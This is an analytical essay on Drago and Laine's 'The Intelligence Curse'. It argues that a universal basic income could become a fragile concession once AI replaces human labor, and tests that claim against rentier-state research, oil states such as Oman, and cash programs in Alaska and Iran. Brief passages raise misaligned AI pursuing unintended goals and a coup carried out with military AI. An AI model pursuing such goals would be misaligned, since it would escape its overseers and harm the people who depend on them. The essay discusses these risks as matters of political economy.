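# Universal basic income as a fragile concession: the argument of The Intelligence Curse

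## The essays and the idea of the resource curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is a series of essays about what happens to ordinary people once machines can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Its central claim is that governments and companies spend money on schools, roads, wages and welfare largely because productive people bring them taxes and profits, and that this incentive disappears if AI brings in the money instead. Drago and Laine compare this future to many oil-exporting states, where the government lives on oil revenue and has little need of its people's work.

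The comparison is relevant to universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone in a population, with no work requirement or means test. UBI is the most often discussed remedy for mass unemployment from AI. Drago and Laine think it would be fragile because it would depend on the goodwill of whoever pays for it.

### How the argument grew

The argument took about four months to reach its full form. On 28 December 2024 Laine, who writes online as L Rudolf L, posted an essay titled *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Both authors define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in OpenAI's words as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Laine had often heard people say that money would not matter after AGI, but he thought that by default it would matter more.

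Drago took up the point in early January 2025 in his own first essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*. He set out to name the phenomenon Laine had described and to collect evidence for it, which he drew from oil states, and he left solutions for later. The joint series followed in April 2025, with both essays rewritten and new chapters on how firms shed staff, on the social contract and on remedies. Some claims in the series are more cautious. Drago had written that rentier states end "in most cases" in abject poverty for all but a few, and the series changes this to "in many cases". By September 2025 Drago had also co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that takes a privacy-preserving approach to AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

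"Labor-replacing AI" means AI that, combined with robotics, does most paid human work better, faster or more cheaply, so that human labor loses most of its market value. "Powerful actors" are states, corporations and bureaucracies that command large resources. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that these actors look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the incentive to invest in people once powerful actors can rely on AI instead.

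### Where the idea of the rentier state comes from

A rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from working. Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross traces the modern meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 study of Iran applied the term to states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments.

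In 1987, Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition of a rentier state to one where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it, and only a few people help generate it while the majority distribute or spend it. The definition does not require oil, and Ross notes that it would include many mineral exporters but not crop exporters, since farming needs many workers and the proceeds go mostly to private sellers.

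Beblawi's requirement that rent come from abroad is hard to apply to AI. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, he argued that domestic rent, even if large, does not make a rentier economy. A US government that taxed American AI companies on their sales to American customers would be collecting domestic rent. But Beblawi excluded such rent because he thought it could not last without a vigorous productive sector at home, and hence a productive class alongside the rentiers. If AI systems did the producing, there would be a productive sector without a productive class. The analogy can therefore still hold, but only if the theory is extended beyond the cases its founders had in mind.

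Giacomo Luciani, who edited a 1987 volume on the subject with Beblawi, argued that a government with enough oil money can tax its people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax press less hard for a say in government. The argument rests on a reading of English and French history in which demands for representation arose because monarchs tried to raise taxes. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, disputed that it applies to the Middle East, where he found that predatory taxation had produced revolts but no pressure for democracy.

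A decade later, Terry Lynn Karl made the broadest version of the claim in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997). The book compares Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia, which had little in common except petroleum but had similar disappointments after the oil booms of the 1970s. Karl argued that the revenues a state collects, how it collects them and how it uses them "define its nature". Officials with petroleum money let their other means of raising revenue decline, and they get used to spending where they would otherwise have to govern. Karl allowed for an exception where a country had done serious state-building before the resource arrived, and included Norway for comparison.

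Drago and Laine take from this tradition the idea that a state's source of revenue shapes what it needs from its people. A government funded by income tax gains much more when its citizens become engineers than one funded by oil. They use the label "rentier state" for states that rely predominantly on resource rents instead of taxes, but they apply it loosely. Their examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman, yet according to the figures in *The Intelligence Curse*, oil supplies 75 percent of Saudi state revenue and only about 30 percent of Norway's.

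The geographer Richard Auty first used the phrase "resource curse" in print in 1993. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, defines it as the adverse effects of natural resource wealth on a country's economic, social or political well-being. Scholars still argue about its causes and extent. Petroleum is the only resource they have consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions, so oil is the right comparison for Drago and Laine to use, and "resources" in general would be a doubtful one.

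### Oil, laptops and steam engines

The Intelligence Curse gives three reasons for likening AI to coal or oil rather than to the plow, the steam engine or the computer. First, AI takes immense capital to develop. Second, a few players will probably control it: the labs that build it, the states where those labs are based, and the companies that supply the raw materials, chips, robots and electricity. Third, those who earn rents from AI will not need people for revenue.

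Independence from workers matters most here. Railways also needed a lot of capital, and a few companies often controlled them, but they could not run without drivers, clerks and engineers. A concentrated industry that still needs a large workforce has to pay its workers and benefits from their health and literacy.

Drago and Laine use an imaginary office to show the difference between a tool, which raises the value of the person using it, and a substitute for that person. In the 2000s, a chief executive buys laptops for the staff. Each analyst gets more done, but the company needs its analysts as much as before because nobody can give a laptop a task in plain English and leave it to do the work. In a hypothetical 2030, a lab releases a system that completes any task 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than a junior employee. It costs $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 percent. Keeping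 a person involved now makes the work slower and worse, and a company that keeps its junior staff out of loyalty loses to a competitor that does not.

Drago extended the oil comparison from ownership to reliability. A driver picks the right grade of gasoline and knows what it will do, while an employer interviews candidates, checks their references and still takes a gamble. Drago expects AI to let companies buy intelligence the way they buy fuel.

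The Intelligence Curse also proposes a way to tell whether the curse has begun, based on the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share was 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the essays, it should rise as AI companies grow and wages shrink, and the curse will be taking hold when state budgets look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mining supplies about a third of revenue. This measure is useful but rough. Companies that employ millions of people pay corporate tax too, so a rising share would show that governments depend less on taxing wages, but not that companies had stopped needing workers.

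Oil states face two pressures that Drago and Laine expect AI to remove. Oil runs out, or buyers switch to other energy. Saudi Arabia plans to build up other industries under Vision 2030, which Drago and Laine connect with the kingdom's attempts to reform its treatment of women. An AI-rich state would have no similar decline to prepare for. Drago conceded that computing capacity or energy could run short, but expected computing to keep getting cheaper and energy to get greener.

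The other pressure on a ruler who lives on oil money is the need to hire soldiers, police officers, tax clerks and engineers, and to keep at least those people content. *The Intelligence Curse* expects AI and robotics to replace humans "across the economy, military, and government bureaucracy entirely". AI could itself serve as the army that a ruler would otherwise have to pay for with oil money. This is the larger of the two differences between oil and AI, because it affects what people can refuse to do as well as what they earn.

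### Capital in place of labor

The comparison with oil rests on Laine's argument about capital. He uses "labor" to mean human mental and physical effort that produces something of value, and "capital" to mean things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centers and software, as well as the money that can pay for them. He claims that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labor. A loom replaces one kind of work, but a data center running capable enough software could replace almost any kind. Owners of capital would then no longer have to share the proceeds with workers to get things done.

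It is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money today. Laine's example was the rocket business, where Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had far more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX still dominated it. He saw three obstacles: people without talent in a field struggle to judge it in others, talented people are rare, and the best of them often care about something other than pay, such as an artistic vision or a mission. Drago and Laine argue that AI removes all three. Anyone with enough money can run copies of the same excellent AI researcher, competition between the copies lowers the price, and an AI mathematician will check dull code all day if told to. Rich people can then turn their money directly into results, and people who start with skill but no money lose their usual way to get ahead.

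The series relies on other people's work to explain what happens to wages in such an economy. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled an economy in which machines take over a growing share of tasks, and in their default case wages collapse. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, described several ways this could happen. When machine labor is abundant, capital becomes the scarce input and earns the returns. Land and other fixed inputs can also receive a growing share of output, as land did before industrialization. And AI systems can work for less than the cost of the food a person needs. Barnett guessed that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125, which leaves plenty of room for human work to keep its value for decades.

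In his original essay, Laine granted that governments could pay a UBI out of AI wealth, and he calculated how little generosity it might take. If American billionaires gave away 1 percent of their fortunes, the gift would be equivalent to $500,000 for every person on Earth once those fortunes had doubled 16 times, a growth of roughly 70,000-fold. He thought this would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months.

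In his best case, Laine pictures a richer but more unequal and far more static Norway, where AI plays the part of oil, the benefits reach everyone, and everyone lives well. Norway's oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when the series appeared, over $300,000 for each inhabitant. But people in Laine's imagined Norway have no way to rise. Those with capital at the moment of transition keep their advantage for good, and a person's standing depends on what their family did beforehand. He compares this to feudal society, with an uncle on the technical staff at OpenAI in place of an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field. In his worse cases, a few owners hold nearly unchecked power, or humanity dies out. The economy is the same in the good and bad outcomes, but the owners choose to do different things with it.

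### Timing, competition and the usual answer

All this assumes that labor-replacing AI will arrive, and fairly soon. Drago put the chance of AGI within 1 to 20 years at over 90 percent, and expected the outcome to be locked in 1 to 5 years after systems that beat people at most economic activity become widely available. The joint series is less exact. It expects AI to replace office work before physical work, because robotics looked further off, and lists regulation, unions, cost and skeptical managers among the things that could slow the process. Developments since then favor the shorter timelines for office work. In April 2025 the series could cite models that resolved 49 percent of a set of real programming problems. By June 2026 Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reported that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies,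 Anthropic, and writing code is well short of replacing all labor.

The Intelligence Curse also assumes that several states and companies hold powerful AI and compete with one another, and that people still direct the systems, at least for a while. In this account, competition creates pressure to spend less on people, because a government or company that spends on them has less to spend on keeping up. A single dominant power would not face this pressure, which could be good or bad. Some readers objected that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous enough to make unemployment a minor worry. The authors agreed about the danger but replied that they were describing a pressure likely to operate in many futures, not forecasting a single one. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the argument to futures in which people keep control of AI and states or companies compete.

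In those worlds UBI looks like the obvious policy. Most help for the unemployed assumes that there is another job to move to. Retraining prepares a person for that job, and wage insurance makes up the difference if it pays less. Neither helps if the jobs are gone for good. Most households also get their spending money from paid work. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) cites the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that an economy without jobs therefore needs another way to get purchasing power to consumers. A universal payment does that, and no one has to determine who lost a job to a machine.

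Interest in basic income has spread well beyond its old supporters. Mureithi reported in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (2026) that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, long cautious about basic income, now accepts that it deserves serious consideration. Elon Musk promises a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI is less enthusiastic about cash alone than he used to be. He would rather give citizens a stake in AI wealth or a share of computing power, according to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026).

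Amodei is the clearest current advocate of UBI among the people building AI, but his support is conditional. He would start by measuring job losses better and giving employers incentives to keep staff. If AI permanently drives down the demand for labor, he expects much of the workforce to need long-term income support, and he names UBI as one form of it. He would fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. The owners of AI would therefore pay for the support, and the people receiving it would have no labor to withhold from them.

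## How people would lose the power to secure a basic income

Drago and Laine say that those in power have two reasons to look after people: money and the threat of losing power. A basic income is safe as long as the two together are strong enough to justify its cost. Labor-replacing AI would remove the financial reason and weaken the political one, which depends on people's ability to vote or, in a dictatorship, to revolt.

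### From bargaining to goodwill

The financial reason to provide for people covers more than wages. A software company offers free meals and laundry because its engineers could leave for a competitor, and it could stop offering them once AI wrote the software. Demand for human work would not be enough to keep that work funded, either. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would still want a human teacher in the classroom, but they think no powerful actor would have a financial reason to fund the school.

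Companies' need for customers gives them only a weak reason to support a UBI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, puts consumer spending at about 70 percent of US output and the share paid to labor at about 60 percent. Wages therefore pay for most of what people buy. If taxes on companies replaced those wages, companies as a group would be giving customers the money to buy from them, and would gain little from the sales. Drago and Laine expect companies to trade increasingly with one another and to serve the goals of the very rich.

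The political reason weakens because most threats depend on people being hard to replace. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that needs human soldiers and police to put down a revolt cannot badly mistreat the population it recruits them from, and that these forces can refuse orders. AI surveillance could find the organizers of a protest early, and autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers who might refuse to fire.

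Drago and Laine are less sure about coups. If machines did the fighting, a coup would need fewer people's cooperation, but software permissions might control an army more tightly than custom and loyalty do. Either way, ordinary people would gain no leverage, since the plotters would be insiders.

People would then depend on goodwill for a basic income. In *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, a 2025 article for Time, Drago and Laine described work as most people's "primary bargaining chip" and urged readers to own a part of the AI economy "rather than just hoping for UBI that might never come". The phrase "fragile concession" summarizes this view but does not appear in the essays.

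In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, published in the same month as Drago's first essay, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) also argued that elites would have no incentive to support UBI once they stopped depending on other people's work. But Carvalho presented this as part of an unlikely catastrophe, whereas Drago and Laine call it the default outcome.

### Passing a basic income and keeping it

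The essays conflate the claim that governments will not enact an adequate UBI with the claim that a UBI they did enact would not last, but evidence for one is not always evidence for the other.

For the first claim, Drago and Laine begin with public budgets. Interest rates and debts are high, and they cite a forecast that US Social Security will run out of reserves in 2033. They expect growth to be fast enough to fund a widespread UBI only when general-purpose robots arrive, after office workers have lost their jobs. The period in between could be painful, but people would have the most leverage then, because unemployed office workers would still vote and armies would still consist of people. A government could introduce a small payment during this period and let it grow with the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly suggests a UBI tied to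 total output or total capital.

Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to discourage a UBI. Much of the money would come from taxing AI companies, and a state that taxed them heavily could fall behind one that did not. This risk grows with the size of the payment. A UBI worth 2 percent of national output would hardly decide a race between great powers, but one worth 30 percent might.

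Their historical evidence comes from *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel concluded that large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. This is better evidence against equal ownership of AI than against a basic income, because a UBI sets a floor under incomes and can exist alongside growing inequality, as it might in Laine's rich but static Norway. Carvalho notes that all the advanced economies built welfare states, with pensions and unemployment insurance, to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. Large transfers can therefore come about without a catastrophe, although in Carvalho's account they required the threat of revolution.

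Non-citizens pose a harder problem, which would remain even if every rich democracy paid its own citizens generously. If AI profits collect in a few countries, most of the world's people will have no vote in the states that can tax those profits. Drago and Laine doubt that even the United States would extend a UBI to foreigners, and they foresee "a global caste system based on country of birth". They also expect emigrating to become harder, since countries admit immigrants mainly for their work.

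*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* says that no country has permanently adopted a UBI and that the policy is expensive, but that some form of it may become necessary if machines do nearly all work. No country has yet faced that situation, so past reluctance is weak evidence of what governments would do then.

Drago and Laine base the second claim, that a UBI would not last, on how concessions work in dictatorships. Some rulers have built welfare states because they feared a revolt. But the incentive to neglect people remains, and such regimes "could always revert back to repression" when the threat fades. This is plausible, but applying it to a UBI in a democracy also requires showing that elections would stop protecting the payment. Drago and Laine themselves regard democracy as a likely precondition for escaping the curse.

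The two claims also imply different remedies. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early would help get a UBI passed, but a later government could still repeal the tax. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, which would be harder to repeal but would still depend on the government obeying the courts.

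### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the parts of the argument fit together. It is an illustration and not Drago and Laine's own model. Suppose that a payer, such as a government, keeps a basic income as long as

T ≤ R + pL

T is the cost of the payment, and R is the return the payer gets from the recipients, for example in taxes on their work. p is the chance that the payer would lose its power by refusing to pay, and L is how much it would lose in that case. If the payer also cares about the recipients, the right-hand side includes a goodwill term, G. The units are arbitrary.

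| Case | Cost (T) | R + pL + G | Payer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still work | 10 | 8 + 0.1 × 50 + 0 = 13 | Keeps the payment |
| AI does the work | 10 | 0 + 0.1 × 50 + 0 = 5 | Stops paying 10 |
| AI also makes provision cheaper | 4 | 0 + 0.1 × 50 + 0 = 5 | Keeps the payment |
| The payer has goodwill worth 6 | 10 | 0 + 0.1 × 50 + 6 = 11 | Keeps the payment |
| Secure elections raise p to 0.3 | 10 | 0 + 0.3 × 50 + 0 = 15 | Keeps the payment |

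Each of the three changes is enough on its own to preserve the payment, but only while people keep some power to punish a refusal. If surveillance and autonomous weapons cut p to 0.02, the expected loss from refusing falls from 5 to 1. Cheaper provision alone is then not enough, because the payment still costs 4. Goodwill alone is not enough either, because goodwill worth 6 plus the expected loss of 1 is less than the full cost of 10. The payment continues if provision is cheap and the payer also has goodwill.

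In the second case, the payment might shrink to whatever keeps the public quiet rather than disappear, because a payer who would no longer spend 10 still has reason to spend up to 5. That would be co-optation, which is worse than a secure income but much better than destitution.

L could also rise if AI makes holding power more valuable. The payer would then have more to lose, which seems to favor the recipients, but would also have more reason to spend money on lowering p.

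### Whether votes would be enough

In a working democracy, people who had lost their jobs to AI could become a majority, and no party could easily cut their income. Governments already pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, and the pensioners' votes help protect those payments. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) thought that economic growth and the capacity of democratic governments to respond might soften AI's harmful effects in advanced democracies. Drago and Laine partly agree, writing that a stable, effective democracy can override the incentives of capital. But they doubt that democracy would stay effective once governments needed people only for their votes.

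Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep a state working for them. They control it explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because the state needs people to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and obey its laws. Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The paper describes a state that still holds elections, but whose politicians rely on AI to advise on, write and carry out laws. Its citizens might live well, and the paper mentions UBI as one way they could share in growth while losing influence over the economy. A generous UBI could thus make it harder for people to notice that they were losing the power to defend it.

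The history of democracy gives this worry some support. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, when rulers needed soldiers and taxes. Industrial employers later depended on educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to the rich. Automated armies and factories would weaken both kinds of dependence.

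Von Knebel adds that elites tolerate democracy more readily when voters demand less redistribution. If automation widens the gap between rich and poor, democracy costs the rich more just as it becomes less useful to them. Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk made much the same prediction in *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016).

But von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. If that is right, losing the ability to revolt would matter less than Drago and Laine suppose. Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, though, since people don't need guns to hold a general strike or fill the capital with a crowd. Von Knebel's review also cites research that explains democratic reform in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as an attempt to prevent unrest. Von Knebel notes that autonomous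 weapons may spread to groups outside the state, which would restore some of the public's power to threaten it but would also arm terrorists.

There are few cases from which to judge whether an established democracy can outlive the conditions that produced it. One study in von Knebel's review found that economic development helps prevent a slide toward autocracy but does not help stop one that has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that had begun to slide avoided breakdown. Rich democracies would therefore enter the AI transition less likely to begin such a slide, but they could lose that advantage.

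*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, finds that in them technology keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. These two trends may not happen together, because advanced chips depend on long supply chains and fairly stable governments. A society whose institutions were failing might stop improving its AI before people had lost all their usefulness. That would protect people's leverage, but through an institutional failure that hardly anyone would choose.

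Institutional reform might help as well. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a self-published reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. These might be harder to lobby than a parliament, but they too would need officials and police to carry out their decisions.

A basic payment could outlast democracy, but its recipients would then have no say in how large it was. Von Knebel suggests that elites might still fund minimal services to consolidate their power, as rulers in the Gulf do now, and that such autocracies could be the most stable.

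### Abundance and kindness

Another objection is that AI will make everything so cheap that generosity will cost almost nothing. Laine's calculation about billionaires' fortunes shows how far this could go. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would leave people better off and make competition less intense. But they reply that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power.

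Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even while total output grows. People on a UBI could then afford more and more software and entertainment but still be unable to pay the rent.

Few legislators would let people starve to save a little money, and in a rich enough world a handful of kind owners could support everyone else. But such decency has not made payments secure, even where the recipients could vote. The US Congress expanded the child tax credit in 2021, and child poverty fell sharply. Congress then let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose again.

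Drago and Laine's main answer is again competition, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect rivals to displace anyone who resists replacing people with AI. This answer is convincing when generosity is expensive, but much weaker when a decent income for everyone costs a tiny share of output, because being generous is then only a tiny disadvantage. Abundance and kindness together are good reasons to expect that people would be fed and housed, but much weaker reasons to think they could object if the payments stopped.

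### Competition between AI companies

Another objection is that AI may not produce lasting rents as oil does. An oil field stays valuable for years, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If several companies sell similar systems, competition should push down prices and leave little rent to collect.

This would weaken the claim that a few AI companies will own the economy, but it would not restore the value of human work. Carvalho argues that the concentration of economic power depends on how well the leading AI companies are protected from competition, but that elites would lose their reasons to support ordinary people either way. Cheap AI would replace workers faster than expensive AI. The gains might go to the owners of land, energy and chips, or to consumers through lower prices.

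Competition would still matter for a basic income because it would change what a government could tax. If competition kept AI companies' profits small, a UBI funded only by those profits could run short, even in a rich economy. The government would then have to tax land, energy or capital in general, and a wider group of owners would have reason to resist.

### Faster dangers

Some readers think this process is too slow to matter. They argue that if people lose control of the future, the cause will probably be a coup, AI-made propaganda or a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role, so protecting that role helps defend against them. He conceded that the essays contain little about propaganda and culture.

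The reply works less well for an early coup. A small group that controlled enough military AI could seize power while most people still had jobs. In the worked example's terms, p would fall to almost nothing while R was still high. The new rulers would have a reason to keep people working, but no election could force them to pay anyone out of work.

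## What oil states and cash payments show

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of Drago and Laine's argument, because some of their rulers have for decades had plenty of money and little need for their people's work. Some of these rulers built schools and hospitals for everyone, while others kept nearly all the money.

### Why some oil rulers are generous

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, try to explain why some oil rulers spend on their people and others don't. Rentier theorists expected oil rulers to buy political quiet with jobs, services or cash, while economists who modeled such rulers mathematically expected them to neglect the public. Eibl and Hertog argue that both can be right. An oil ruler keeps the money unless faced with an organized mass movement that wants to take over the central government, in which case the ruler spends on health and education to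 draw people away from the movement.

Their idea came from Oman. Sultan Said ruled the country when oil was found there in the mid-1960s, and he shared almost none of the proceeds. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schooling bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then a Marxist revolt had grown in the southern region of Dhofar, and in 1969 a second group began organizing young Omanis across the country. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos used force as well as welfare, and in 1975 he still spent 45 percent of a much larger budget on defense and security.

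From 1995 to 2014, Equatorial Guinea and Oman each received slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person, but in Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle kept the wealth. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Child mortality normally covers the first five years of life and infant mortality only the first, so using the same measure for both countries would, if anything, widen the gap in 2010. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer only in the mid-1990s, so its rulers had little oil money to withhold for more than half of the years between 1971 and 2010.

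Eibl and Hertog tested whether Oman was typical by comparing countries that faced a revolutionary movement with a weighted mix of countries that did not, chosen to match each threatened country's earlier record. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after the threat began than in the matched mix. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent gain in countries without much oil, or where the rebels wanted to secede. The enrollment result rests on only nine threatened oil states, and the effect was clear only for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution.

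Drago and Laine quote this paper to support their claim that oil rulers neglect people by default. But Eibl and Hertog took that idea from earlier theory, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less welfare than rulers without oil. Their evidence therefore supports the political half of Drago and Laine's argument (that rulers provide for people who can threaten them) much better than the financial half.

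Oman also counts against the prediction that rulers withdraw concessions once the danger has passed. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government has kept providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programs last partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. That explanation holds only while rulers fear such opposition. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to remove that fear, and no Omani government has yet had these tools.

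### Democracy before oil

In a democracy, people may not need to rebel to make the government share. Drago and Laine cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) as evidence that states with strong democracies before oil escape the damage. The paper compares each of 12 developing countries with a synthetic twin, a weighted average of countries that had a similar economy and level of democracy before the oil shock but had no comparable shock themselves. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the country and its twin after the shock.

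Most of the 12 countries became less democratic than their twins, and the gap usually grew with time. About 25 years after its shock, Cameroon scored −4 on a scale from −10 to +10, while its twin scored about 5. India and Colombia, the only two countries that were highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change.

This evidence supports Drago and Laine less firmly than they suggest. Two countries are very few to base a rule on, and Norway was not in the sample. The "shock" in the main test is the year when the rate of new discoveries peaked, not the year of the first find. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers who expect less new oil take more control to keep what remains for themselves. If AI never runs out, as Drago and Laine believe, it would not give rulers this motive.

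Norway is the success Drago and Laine most admire, but they explain why few countries could copy it. When companies struck oil there in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. No country can build all that in the few years it may have to prepare for AI.

But the rich democracies where many of the leading AI companies are based already have something like Norway's starting point. Their problem is whether good institutions would hold once most people stopped earning, which can't be learned from Norway because Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

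### Doubts about the resource curse

Some political scientists doubt that oil harms politics at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that earlier studies covered short periods and compared countries that differed in many other ways. A lasting feature of a country, such as a long history of weak government, could explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to see how each country changed as its resource income changed. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy.

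Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years up to the 1970s but wrong about the years since. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, the countries without significant oil democratized more than twice as often as those with it. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil states.

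Their explanation bears directly on AI. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies, known as the Seven Sisters, kept most of the profits from oil in the developing world. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced companies to accept contracts that were better for the state, and the profits began to reach rulers. Oil seems to have protected dictators only once the state collected those profits.

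AI profits now go to private companies, as oil profits once did. Taxing those companies heavily enough to fund a UBI would make a government more like an oil state, because its budget would rely on a few companies instead of on its people's work. UBI, the usual remedy, could therefore deepen the dependence that Drago and Laine warn about. But Andersen and Ross studied how dictatorships become democracies, and an existing democracy may be better able to handle such money.

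Researchers still disagree about whether there is a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, found large differences between regions and substantial evidence against any such curse. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus, but think there is substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they blame the threats to democracy in Guyana, a new oil producer, mainly on winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and on politicians with little commitment to democratic rules.

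Oil may also make people both richer and less free. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Brock Smith (2013) studied major discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been rich in resources before. Income per person rose and stayed higher, education improved and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions got weaker. The gains contradict Drago and Laine's claim that ordinary people's living standards suffer under the resource curse. The overall pattern fits rather well with the worry that a generous UBI could hide a loss of power.

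Drago answered some of these doubts online, after a reader rejected the standard story of the curse and objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to compare. He argued that incentives are important, citing Karl's argument about state revenue and the sociologist Miguel Centeno's work on Latin America. Nineteenth-century Peru earned so much from guano, bird droppings used as fertilizer, that it abolished an unpopular tax in 1855 and put off building a modern tax system. By 1900, nitrate and iodine supplied half of Chile's revenue.

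Karl also expected countries that depend on the same export to develop similar states, and Oman and Equatorial Guinea seem to contradict this. But Eibl and Hertog found that threatened rulers of oil states expanded welfare without building generally stronger administrations. Two oil states could therefore be equally weak at taxing and regulating but differ greatly in how much welfare they provide.

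The history Drago cites shows that easy money can stop a government from ever developing close ties with its people. Rich countries built those ties long ago, and closing schools and stopping pensions that millions of voters already rely on would be much harder than never providing them. The record of poor countries that struck oil therefore probably overstates the danger to rich ones.

### What happened to three cash payments

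Oil rulers mostly hand out jobs, subsidies and services, so cash programs are more direct evidence about a UBI. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned investment fund built on oil revenue. A formula in state law sets the total payout at roughly half of the fund's average annual earnings over five years.

In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for Alaska's dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature could set the amount annually, regardless of the formula. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators have not paid the full formula amount since. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when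 a dollar bought about three times as much.

Alaska's dividend has lasted more than 40 years, but voters could not protect its value even when they elected a governor who promised to restore it. Alaska has no state income tax, so a bigger dividend leaves less money for schools and other services. Many voters who want a bigger check also want those services.

Iran's payments lost far more of their value. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the price of fuel and bread, which it had long subsidized, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month in compensation, then worth about $45. It left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, and by the early 2020s inflation had wiped out about nine-tenths of its purchasing power. The government didn't have to repeal the program or face the anger that a repeal would have caused. Tying a UBI to prices or to national output would prevent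 this kind of cut for as long as the government kept to the rule.

In 2021, an expansion of the US child tax credit let parents with little or no income claim the full amount, which made the credit more like a basic income. After the first payments, the share of low-income households with children that did not have enough to eat fell by about a quarter. Congress had enacted the expansion for only one year, so opponents could end it by blocking its renewal, without needing a majority to repeal it. The expansion lapsed. The older credit survived, and Congress raised it in 2025, but the poorest parents again cannot claim the full amount.

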